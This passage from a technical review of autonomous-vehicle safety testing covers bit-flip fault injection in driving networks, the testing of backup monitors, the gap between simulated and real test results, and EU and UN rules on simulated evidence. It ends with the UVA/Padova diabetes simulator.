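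To choose the bits, they picked the 100 weights that most strongly affect the predicted path. They then flipped the bits of these weights one at a time on recorded drives and kept the flip that changed the path most in the desired direction, for instance towards faster driving or to the left. They repeated this to find the second bit. Nearly all the chosen bits belonged to the sign or the exponent.

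The simulated car started at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. In the four scenarios, the car drove through a bend, the vehicle ahead slowed down or stopped, or another vehicle cut in. The team injected the fault either at a random time or at a dangerous moment, such as when the car was less than 2.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and getting closer. The table gives the share of runs with each result.

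| Bits | Moment | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Hit a vehicle ahead | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, in the 20 most important weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Chosen | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen | Dangerous | 42% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing the right bits mattered far more than choosing the right moment. Timing mattered in the stopping-distance example because a frozen command lasts only half a second, whereas the wrong weights stayed in use for the rest of the run, including the dangerous moment. The random moments were also limited to between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

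The team repeated part of the experiment on a newer version of openpilot with a redesigned network. In two of the scenarios, injecting faults into chosen bits made the car hit something ahead in 27.5% of the runs.

These percentages come from flipping the most harmful bits out of 53 billion combinations, so they are not failure rates for openpilot. A cosmic ray can flip bits in memory, but it would hit them at random, and the random flips caused no accidents. An attacker who could change the memory might choose the harmful bits. Memory with ordinary error correction would also detect two wrong bits in the same block, although it couldn't correct them. A well-designed system could then reload the network or stop, whereas the simulated car kept driving with the wrong weights.

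### Testing the backup

Safety-critical systems often have parts that act only when something else fails. Myllyaho and colleagues list monitors that look for signs of failure, simple "safety channels" that can take over, and duplicate components whose outputs the system compares. Only a few of the papers they reviewed report on such measures. A backup rarely acts under normal conditions, so testers have to create the failure it is meant to handle.

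Such a test has to measure how long detection and response take, as well as whether they work. In the stopping example, the car with an obstacle 40 metres ahead can start braking up to a third of a second late and still stop in time. If a monitor takes 0.2 seconds to notice the fault and the backup takes another 0.2 to apply the brakes, the car travels 8 metres in the meantime and crashes, even though both parts worked. Detection and response together have to fit within the time between a fault and the hazard it could cause, which ISO 26262 calls the *fault-tolerant time interval*.

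Testers also need golden runs, which have no injected faults, to count how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily, because a backup that brakes at every shadow would pass all the tests with injected faults.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a simple way to test a safety layer that monitors a driving network. The researchers record the network's commands on an empty road and replay them on a road with an obstacle. The car then behaves as if the network had failed to detect the obstacle, and only the safety layer can prevent a crash. The researchers test every design in the comparison with exactly the same fault. They expected the unprotected car to crash, and an older safety layer to prevent the crash but sometimes brake too cautiously.

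Replaying commands simulates a total failure to detect the obstacle. A network that detects it in some images but not others may be harder to handle, because each detection can indicate to the monitor that the network is working just before the next miss.

The DriveFI experiments suggest that a second, different component can help. When the team deleted obstacles from the software's list, Apollo was more vulnerable than DriveAV. DriveAV has a separate network that looks for free road, so it can avoid an obstacle even when the obstacle-detection network has lost it.

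In the same experiments, the driving software crashed or froze after 7.35% of the 2,400 bit flips in DriveAV, or about 176 runs. On a real road, a car whose software has frozen depends entirely on its backup systems. Jha and colleagues expected such systems to handle these failures but did not test any, so the experiments don't show whether they would.

A program outside the system under test should decide whether a run failed, because a fault can also disable the system's own warnings. Zhao and colleagues found that wrong weights could delay or suppress openpilot's hazard warnings.

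### What safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 recommends fault injection when engineers design components and whole systems, according to *A retargetable fault injection framework for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Fu et al., 2019). Engineers list the ways a part can fail, state how the system should respond to each, and inject each fault to check that it does so.

A successful test shows that the safety mechanism handles the injected fault under the tested conditions. The results depend on which faults engineers inject and when. A team could test every fault on its list with an obstacle 60 metres ahead and never discover that half of them cause a crash at 40 metres. Engineers therefore need to record the car's speed and safety margin when they inject each fault, along with the result.

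### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

DriveFI sets a variable to its highest or lowest possible value, or doubles or halves it. These changes are convenient, but a real fault may produce a less extreme value that is harder to notice. DriveFI also flips bits directly in the results of the processor's instructions, although many real disturbances die out in the circuits before they affect any result. Testers who ignore this will overestimate how often faults do harm.

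To estimate the danger from a fault, engineers need to know how often it occurs, how often it changes a command, and how often that change comes at a dangerous moment. Suppose a car's processor has one bit flip in 10,000 hours, 2% of the flips change a command, and one in 500 of those changes comes at a dangerous moment. The car then has a dangerous fault once in 250 million hours. Simulation can supply the two fractions, but the flip rate has to come from hardware tests or records of failures in use. If the true rate is one flip in 1,000 hours, dangerous faults are ten times as frequent.

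Injecting a half-second delay into a fully virtual test shows what such a delay would do, but not whether the car's own computer ever causes one, because the test leaves that computer out.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can fill part of this gap. Fu and colleagues built a tool that injects faults through the debugging connections already present on many car computers, so that engineers can reuse it on different hardware. They tried it in three hardware-in-the-loop set-ups for automated driving. The tests confirmed some safety properties and revealed shortcomings in several of the systems.

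*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) gives detailed results from such a set-up. CARLA supplies the road and the camera images, while the driving software runs on a small NVIDIA computer designed for vehicles and robots. In one series of tests, Yuan and Kurdahi discarded some of the camera images. The table gives the share of runs in which a car with separate programs for perception, planning and control completed its task.

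| Task | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Driving through a sharp bend | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

The cameras deliver ten images per second, so a loss of 10% means about one missing image per second. That barely affected a car following another at a steady distance, but almost half of the attempts to overtake failed. Engineers who tested only car following would conclude that the system tolerates lost images well.

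Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits in the processors. Errors in the control program did the most harm and errors in perception did the least. This fits the results from Apollo, where the most common dangerous faults were throttle faults. The next image can correct a perception error, but a wrong command affects the car immediately.

The researchers did not run the same faults without the hardware, so their results don't show how much a fully virtual test would have missed. Their main aim was to reduce the work of writing tests. A language model, trained on 600 corrected examples, turns an ordinary scenario and a description of a fault into a new test. About 55% of the tests it wrote for this car ran successfully before this training, compared with 89% afterwards. The three tasks ranked in the same order in the generated tests as in hand-written ones, but the generated tests were milder in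 the hardest case. With 10% of the images lost, 62% of attempts to overtake succeeded in the generated tests, compared with 55% in the hand-written ones.

The team estimates that preparing the tests for one kind of fault takes 10 minutes instead of 12 hours. The hardware still has to run each test at normal speed, so a test takes 12 minutes including preparation, and 1,000 tests take 200 hours. At that pace, testing all 98,400 single-frame faults in one of DriveFI's scenarios would take more than two years, while testing the 561 faults that its search selected would take less than five days. It therefore makes sense to search for dangerous faults in a fully virtual simulation and then repeat only those faults and a random sample of the others on the real computer, using the sample to find out what the search missed.

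## Does a result in simulation hold in the real world?

A simulation predicts whether the real car would crash in the same situation, and it can be wrong in either direction. In their 2026 review of the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term *false alarm* for a simulated failure that doesn't occur in reality, and *false confidence* for the trust that testers place in a car when the simulator has missed a real failure. A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead them to change software that worked, while false confidence can put a dangerous car on the road.

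Suppose a team tests a car in 1,000 simulated scenarios and it fails 50 of them. The team repeats those 50 on a test track, where the car fails 40.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation (50) | 40 | 10 (false alarms) |
| Passes in simulation (950) | Unknown (false confidence) | Unknown |

The track tests fill in only the top row. They show that 80% of the simulated failures are real, but they don't cover the 950 simulated passes. If the real car would also pass all of those, the simulation found every real failure. If it would fail 200 of them, the simulation found only 40 of 240 real failures, or 17%, and the team would still report the same 80%.

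To fill in the bottom row, the team also has to run some of the simulated passes on the track. If it picks 100 at random and the car passes them all, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the simulated passes would fail on the track. There could still be up to 28 undetected failures, compared with the 40 the team found.

The overall rate of agreement between simulation and reality can also be misleading. If the real car fails 5% of scenarios, a useless simulator that passes every scenario still agrees with reality in 95% of them. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish all four numbers in the table, and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark.

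### Twenty-three runs on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that used Scenic and VerifAI to choose tests for a real car driven by Baidu's Apollo software. In the tests, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

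VerifAI generated 1,294 test cases, of which 2% were unsafe in simulation. The team plotted the results and picked seven cases: two failures, three passes that lay close to failures in the plot, and two passes surrounded by other passes. On the track, a motor and pulley moved a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
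|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Pass, close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Clear pass | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The simulated failures recurred in 5 of 8 real-world runs (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. The simulated passes recurred in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%).

In the exception, simulation gave false confidence. The car never came closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian in simulation, but it came within 1.94 metres in the first track run. It kept more than 5.7 metres away in the next two, so a team that ran each case only once could easily have missed the danger.

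One in 15 track runs of simulated passes was unsafe, and simulated passes far outnumber simulated failures. If that rate held for all 1,268 or so passes, about 85 would be unsafe on the track, compared with about 16 of the 26 simulated failures. The true number is probably much lower than 85, because the team chose most of its passes from the risky area, but 15 runs of five cases are too few to be sure.

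Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment. The team had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, and it left out a group of simulated failures with late-starting pedestrians because they were hard to reproduce. To remove the timing errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. They then measured the worst deviation between two paths, counting a metre or a second as 1. It averaged 5 to 11 between the real car and the simulated one, depending on the run, and 1 to 4 among the repeated simulations. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the model didn't fully account for a slight uphill slope. The team concluded that its simulator was good enough to pick out useful track tests, but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

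Data of this kind is expensive to collect, so few teams collect more. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day to run it about 25 times.

### One simulator, both errors

In their 2025 experiments with a small model car, Lambertenghi and colleagues found both kinds of error in the same simulator, on the same course. They tested two driving systems. One uses a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path around them. Each drove in up to four set-ups:

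- a fully virtual test
- a vehicle-in-the-loop test, in which the real car moves but receives simulated sensor data
- a mixed-reality test, in which a program inserts virtual objects into the real car's sensor data
- a real test with real obstacles

The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The hard course had one obstacle in a bend and another just after the bend.

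| System and course | Fully virtual | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
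| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the fully virtual test gave five false alarms for the camera system and missed every failure of the depth-sensor system. In the unfamiliar room, it missed the camera system's failures too. On the easy course alone, the simulator would have seemed perfect. So testers can't call a simulator too strict or too lenient in general, because a comparison with reality applies only to the driving system and conditions tested.

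To find the source of the depth-sensor failures, the team gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated one did. The simulated sensor's data had been too clean to cause the mistakes seen with the real sensor.

Counting failures can also make a test look more realistic than it is. The depth-sensor system failed twice in the vehicle-in-the-loop test and four times in the real world, but in the vehicle-in-the-loop test the car hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different place than in the real-world test. In mixed reality, the car collided in the same place as in the real world.

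Each of these results comes from only three to eight runs. Mixed reality also needs a real car, so it can check a fully virtual test but can't replace it.

### What 235 studies compared

Both experiments compared verdicts, but much of the research on the reality gap measures other things. For a 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 4,195 publications on driving tests in the Scopus database, all from 2018 or later. They kept the 235 that had verifiable peer review and measured or reduced a gap relevant to testing. A study can appear in several rows of the table.

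| What the study did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tried to reduce the gap | 179 |
| Proposed an approach with simulated surroundings, sensing and control | 48 |
| Made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality | 132 |
| Compared how well a system or task performed | 130 |
| Made no substantive evaluation | 16 |
| Used measures from at least two of four families | 61 |
| Used measures from all four families | 3 |

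The 48 studies that used simulation throughout may still have compared their results with real data. Some direct comparisons involve no driving, only simulated and recorded images. In 55 studies, the surroundings, sensing and control in the reference were all real, and 50 of those included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware. Of the 16 studies without a substantive evaluation, 15 proposed a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality but didn't check whether it worked.

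The four families of measures are sensor data, driving behaviour, the vehicle's movement, and safety outcomes such as collisions. They matter because a flaw in the simulator changes a verdict only through a chain of effects. For example, simulated images that are too sharp turn a crash into a pass only if the network detects a pedestrian earlier than it would in reality, the car therefore brakes earlier, and the difference is large enough to prevent the crash. Sharper images may change nothing if the network would have detected the pedestrian anyway. A delay of a few hundredths of a second may matter more if the car stops only just in time.

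Even a study that measures all four families may not show that one effect causes the next, and the reviewers couldn't determine how many studies do. They conclude that a more realistic component doesn't by itself make simulated and real verdicts agree. The model-car experiments support this conclusion. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, the car's movement was real, but the camera system failed all five runs on a course that it completed every time in reality.

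The review shows that a claim such as "validated against real data" can mean anything from comparing images to crashing into a dummy. It counts published studies, so it doesn't show how large the gap between simulation and reality usually is or which remedy works best.

### Does calibration close the gap?

When a simulation's results differ from real measurements, engineers can *calibrate* the model, which means adjusting it until the two match. For example, if a real car takes 15 metres to stop and the simulated one takes 14, they can reduce the simulated braking force.

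Calibration corrects the errors that engineers measure, but it may leave others in place. In the model-car experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues sent the same steering commands to the real and the simulated car. The simulated car's turning radius was 0.16 metres too small (14%) on right turns and 0.81 metres too small (45%) on left turns. Someone who checked only right turns would have missed the larger error and considered the steering model fairly good. The team suspects that the simulated car had been calibrated on right turns and that the real car steers differently to each side.

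Adding detail to a simulation doesn't necessarily make its results hold in the real world. Fremont and colleagues' partners built their virtual test track from hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans, photographs and location data, down to the bumps and cracks in the road, but the simulated car still took the bend too sharply.

Testers also need to check the simulator against data they didn't use to calibrate it. If they calibrate the simulated brakes on ten real stops and check them against the same ten, a good match shows only that the calibration worked for those stops. An eleventh stop, at a different speed or on a different surface, would test whether the simulator is also accurate under other conditions.

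### When two simulators disagree

Another remedy is to run the same scenario in several simulators, which often give different results. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, using a different pair for each of two driving systems. The simple simulators leave out much of the physics, and one of them gives the software the exact positions of obstacles.

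The two simulators gave the same verdict, usually a pass, in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, which is less than a tenth of the scenarios in which at least one did. The paper states that the simple simulators mostly missed failures, but its error rates imply that they more often reported failures that the detailed ones didn't.

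A team that tests a system in two simulators needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose each simulator misses 20% of real failures and gives false alarms in 5% of safe scenarios, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Real failures missed | False alarms in safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Use one simulator | 20% | 5% |
| Count a failure if either simulator reports one | 4% | 9.75% |
| Count a failure only if both report it | 36% | 0.25% |

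*Simulator Ensembles* proposes giving more weight to failures that both simulators report. This reduces false alarms but can increase false confidence. It makes sense when engineers have more failures than they can investigate, but not when they are deciding whether a car is safe to release.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because two simulators can share a flaw, such as a poor model of wet roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss two methods that use several simulators, and find that neither shows that agreement between simulators means agreement with reality. Digital siblings combines the simulators' predictions and compares the result with a digital twin of a model car, while MultiSim searches for failures across simulators.

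### Mixing fast and slow simulators

SimFusion, a form of *multi-fidelity testing*, saves time by using a detailed simulator only when a simple one might give a different verdict. Its developers first run a set of scenarios in both simulators and train a classifier to predict, from a scenario's settings, whether the verdicts will match. During a guided search, each new scenario runs in the simple simulator if the classifier predicts a match with high confidence, and otherwise in the detailed one.

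Sorokin and colleagues gave each method the same amount of time and repeated every search six times. The table shows how many failures the detailed simulator confirmed per search, on average.

| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

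SimFusion found about twice as many failures on average as testing with the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. Collecting the training data takes extra time (7.4 hours for one of the driving systems), but testers can reuse the classifier in later searches.

Most of SimFusion's gain seems to come from mixing fast and slow runs, which any team can do without training anything, rather than from the classifier, which its developers credit. In their own comparison, SimFusion found only 17% more failures for one driving system, and 22% more for the other, than a version that chose between the two simulators at random. Random choice therefore found more than 80% as many failures as the classifier did.

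SimFusion is also much better at finding failures than at showing that a pass can be trusted. Its developers took a sample of scenarios that the car had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one. The car failed 20% of those with a crossing pedestrian and 16% of those on the motorway. The detailed simulator is also only a model, so these figures don't include failures that both simulators miss.

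### Which cases should go to the track?

Only physical tests can reveal what every simulator misses, and there is rarely time for more than a few dozen. Fremont and colleagues' selection of simulated failures and narrow passes is a good starting point. Repeating the failures in physical tests shows how many were false alarms, and the narrow passes are where a small error in the simulator is most likely to hide a real failure. Testers should add a random sample of the remaining passes, because a simulator that omits an effect may give a clear pass to a car that would crash.

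The physical test also has to check the same thing as the simulated one. Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024), in *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, propose a way to ensure this for small drones, whose developers have fewer established test procedures than carmakers. Engineers start from a requirement, such as a limit on how far a drone may stray from its planned path. They also list the conditions in which it has to hold, including wind, light and satellite reception. They then test it at up to four levels:

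1. tests of single software components
2. simulation
3. hardware-in-the-loop tests, for example with a real flight controller connected to a simulator
4. flights in the field

The same test description becomes a script for the simulator and instructions and checklists for the field crew. Testers record the same properties in simulation and in the field. If a drone strays 1 metre from its path in simulation and 3 metres in the field, they can see the difference even if both flights stay within the limit.

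Wind is a likely cause of a gap between simulated and real results. Agrawal and colleagues point out that two popular drone simulators, Gazebo and AirSim, offer only steady wind or turbulence from a statistical model. Neither accounts for how buildings and terrain redirect the air. A drone could pass every simulated test in strong wind and still be blown off course at the corner of a real building, which testers would discover only by flying there.

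The team recommends working through the levels in order, since a failure at a lower level puts fewer people at risk. This is sensible, but if a failed simulation always stops the sequence, only simulated passes reach the field. The testers can then measure false confidence but not false alarms. The reverse is true when a team repeats only its simulated failures on a track. The drone framework is an early proposal with one worked example, so it doesn't yet show how often simulated and real flights agree.

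### Does the simulator have to be perfect?

A simulated result can deserve trust even though every simulator leaves something out. An error in the simulator matters only if it changes the decision that testers base on the result, so how accurate the simulator has to be depends on what they use it for.

| Use | What has to hold in reality |
|---|---|
| Finding failures | Enough of the simulated failures are real to repay the work of checking them |
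| Choosing between two software versions | The version that does better in simulation also does better on the road |
| Passing or failing a system | The verdicts match, especially close to the limit |
| Estimating a crash rate | Testers know how often the simulator is wrong in each direction, and how often each situation occurs |

A simulator that always stops the car half a metre shorter than in reality would be good enough to compare two braking programs, because the error is the same for both. Using it to decide whether either program stops the car in time would be dangerous, because the real car would travel half a metre further.

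Testers can check whether a simulator is accurate enough by running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. Suppose they do this for 19 emergency stops, and the real car never stops more than 0.6 metres beyond the point where the simulated one did. If a twentieth stop comes from the same mix of scenarios, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest overshoot. The chance that the real car overshoots by more than 0.6 metres on the new stop is therefore at most one in 20.

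The team can now use 0.6 metres as a safety margin. If the simulated car stops 1 metre from the pedestrian, it passes. If it stops 0.4 metres away, the real car might not stop in time, so the result is undecided and the team should test the scenario on the track. This is a simple case of *conformal prediction*, which Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest as one way to put limits on the remaining gap. The one-in-20 chance is an average over the whole mix, so the simulator could be almost always right on straight roads and often wrong in bends.

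An imperfect simulator can also make a small number of real tests more informative. Suppose a car keeps an average of 2.1 metres from pedestrians in 50 real drives, and 2.4 metres when the team simulates the same 50. In 10,000 other simulated drives, the average is 2.0 metres. The 50 drives were evidently easier than usual, by 0.4 metres, so a better estimate for the real car in general is 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7 metres. The simulator's constant error of 0.3 metres cancels out. Sim2Val, mentioned earlier, uses paired measurements in this way. If the correlation between real and simulated results were 0.9, and the team ran plenty of simulated drives, it would need only about a fifth as many real drives for the same precision (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). However, the 50 drives have to be a fair sample of the situations in the 10,000.

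### Why a good match may not last

All these methods assume that the next scenario resembles the ones testers have checked. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the real one at 6.3. At 10 km/h, the real car travels only 6 centimetres farther before stopping, which testers might not notice. At 50 km/h, it travels 1.5 metres farther, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

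A guided search makes this problem worse, since some of the scenarios it finds get low scores only because the simulator is wrong there. An error margin measured on ordinary scenarios doesn't apply to them. Similarly, SimFusion's classifier had an F1 score of 0.87 for the pedestrian scenario on data its developers had collected in advance, but 0.74 in a small check of scenarios from the search.

The match between simulation and reality can also be lost when developers retrain the network, replace a sensor or update the simulator. An update that makes rain more realistic may make something else less so. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that repeating every comparison after each change would be as unjustified as repeating none. They want researchers to develop methods for identifying which comparisons a change affects, and to count how many wrong verdicts go undetected when testers repeat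 only those. After replacing a camera, for instance, testers could keep an earlier comparison of braking distances but would have to check again how well pedestrian detection in simulation matches detection in the real world.

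## When do regulators accept simulated evidence?

Regulators of cars, medical devices and aircraft all accept some simulated evidence, but they accept a simulator for a stated purpose, not in general. The developer has to show that it is accurate enough for that purpose. This procedure is called *credibility assessment*, and it has six steps:

1. State what the simulator will be used to show.
2. Judge how much harm a wrong result could do.
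3. Verify that the program solves its equations correctly.
4. Compare its results with real measurements.
5. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin.
6. Control later changes to the simulator.

These steps are law for driverless vehicles in the European Union. They appear in an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

### A parking simulator goes through the steps

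The EU rules cover automated valet parking, so DENSO's parking simulator is a convenient example. Suppose DENSO wanted to submit its results for approval.

The team begins with the claim it wants to support: at up to 10 km/h on dry, level concrete, the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The simulator couldn't support a similar claim about route planning, because it gives the route planner the true positions of obstacles.

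The team then judges how severely a wrong result could injure people and how strongly the simulation influences the decision about the car. Even at 10 km/h, a car can seriously injure a child. Repeating all the close cases on a test track will probably reveal an error in the simulator, but if simulation is the only evidence, nothing else will reveal it. Some models need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for the rest.

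The team can verify the simulator without a car, for example by comparing the simulated stopping distance with the textbook formula. This comparison would expose the 14-centimetre error that comes from keeping the speed constant during each step. The manufacturer also has to look for combinations of inputs that make the simulator behave unrealistically, and must be able to repeat a run exactly even if the model includes random events.

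Next, the team compares the simulator with reality. They stop the real car from several speeds, then hide a dummy between parked cars and record how far away the detector first recognises it. The regulation doesn't set a maximum difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer chooses the measures and the threshold and has to justify them for the intended use.

Suppose the measurements show that the real brakes slow the car at 6.3 to 7 metres per second squared, starting 0.1 to 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian appears.

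| | Best case | Worst case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking | 0.28 m | 0.84 m | 0.56 m |
| Braking distance | 0.56 m | 0.62 m | 0.06 m |
| Total | 0.84 m | 1.46 m | 0.62 m |

The delay causes about nine-tenths of the uncertainty, so before improving the brake model, the team should measure the delay more precisely on the car's own computer, which a fully virtual test leaves out. Until then, the team needs a safety margin of 0.62 metres if the simulator uses the best-case values.

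Finally, the manufacturer has to store every version of the simulator whose results it submits and describe the whole assessment in a "simulation handbook". If DENSO later raised the car's speed to 30 km/h, the margin would have to grow from 0.62 to about 2.2 metres, so the assessment made at 10 km/h would no longer be enough.

This example also shows a weakness in the regulation. Manufacturers are expected to choose comparison scenarios well enough to ensure that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios, but no limited set of comparisons can guarantee that.

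### What EU law requires besides simulation

An EU approval authority may use evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, but it may not approve a driverless vehicle on simulation alone. It has to conduct or witness a minimum set of real tests, where relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain. The table gives examples.

| Test | Place | What the vehicle has to do |
|---|---|---|
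| Lane keeping | Track | Stay in its lane for at least 5 minutes, including with another vehicle close beside it |
| Crossing pedestrian | Track | Avoid a dummy that crosses at 5 km/h |
| Crossing cyclist | Track | Avoid a dummy that crosses at 15 km/h |
| Braking vehicle ahead | Track | Avoid a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more |
| Harmless object | Track | Not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a manhole lid or a small branch |
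| Junctions and roundabouts | Road | Adapt to the layout, with and without other traffic |

The harmless-object test checks for the "ghost braking" that the SMIRK team treated as a hazard. The tests where another vehicle cuts in must include some cases in which no car could avoid the collision.

The authority chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and other test values, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for particular tests. The manufacturer also has to convince the authority that the vehicle is safe in conditions that nobody tests physically. Simulation is most useful here, because a track test covers a handful of speeds and distances while a simulator can cover thousands in between. It can support a claim about those conditions if the credibility assessment covers them, but it can't by itself show that the vehicle is safe enough to approve.

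The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures by which the company finds and controls risks. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer has to report serious crashes without delay and show every year that the vehicles' safety record is consistent with the assessment made before their release. These reports can reveal that a simulator underestimated the risk, but only after the public has been exposed to it.

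The authority's own check of the simulator can be quite limited. It must assess the manufacturer's documents, but it can choose whether to check the simulator with physical tests as well. It must not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation team's competence with its own. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has written technical guidance for assessing a simulator's credibility.

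*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules for driverless vehicles in March 2026. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year. The amendment adds the safety requirements needed to lift this limit for valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h. In one test, the authority places the smallest road user the vehicle can detect in up to eight positions, such as behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp. The amendment didn't change the credibility assessment or the ban on relying solely on simulation.

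### The UN rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted international rules for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different agreements.

UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Manufacturers therefore can't obtain approval under it in 2026.

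The second text is a Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 agreement. Countries can write it into their own law, but it doesn't create an approval by itself. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US position. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the agency has no approval step before sale where it would accept or reject a simulator.

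According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on this kind of safety assurance instead of explicit performance figures.

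That leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. The guidance on how to interpret both texts was still a draft in the spring, with a revision planned for a meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Clear guidance matters particularly for Regulation No. 185, because if one country's authority accepts a poor simulator, the other members may have to recognise the approval.

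### How to measure a simulated camera

The EU regulation requires manufacturers to compare their sensor models with reality, but doesn't specify which measurements to use. The French project PRISSMA developed detailed protocols for AI-based transport systems between 2021 and 2024. Its members included LNE, France's national metrology laboratory, as well as automotive suppliers and research institutes.

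In *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues assess each part of a simulator separately: the software platform, the sensors, the vehicle's motion, radio communication, traffic and bad weather. To check a camera model, they photograph standard charts with a real camera and recreate the pictures with the simulated one. A pattern of dots shows how much the lens distorts the image, an evenly lit target shows the noise, and a chart of coloured squares shows how the camera responds to colour. They compare three real cameras with their simulated versions.

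Even a small optical error can matter. If the simulated lens has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and puts a point 10 pixels too far to the side, a pedestrian 20 metres away appears 20 centimetres out of place. This is more likely to matter when the pedestrian is at the edge of the lane than in the middle.

For satellite positioning, the team compares the distribution of the simulated receiver's errors with that of the real receiver's. Large errors should be equally common in both, though the errors need not match at each moment. The team makes this comparison with and without signals reflected off surfaces, because reflections can make a vehicle's estimated position much less accurate.

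PRISSMA's protocol for a whole system has three stages:

1. Describe the real service, including its vehicles, its sensors and any equipment along the road.
2. Run the real system on a controlled test site that represents the service.
3. Run the system in a digital twin of the same site.

Because the second and third stages use the same layout, differences between their results point to errors in the simulator. But the comparison doesn't show how well the test site represents the real service. If a shuttle's route passes a street market and the site has no stalls, the simulator could match the site perfectly and still miss the shuttle's most difficult situation.

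### Virtual patients instead of animals

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials of automated insulin delivery. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova had developed the simulator.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a diabetes simulator with 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The same equations describe how meals and insulin change each patient's blood glucose, but quantities such as insulin sensitivity vary between patients. The simulator runs in a closed loop and also models the errors of commercial glucose sensors and the way insulin pumps deliver small, separate doses.

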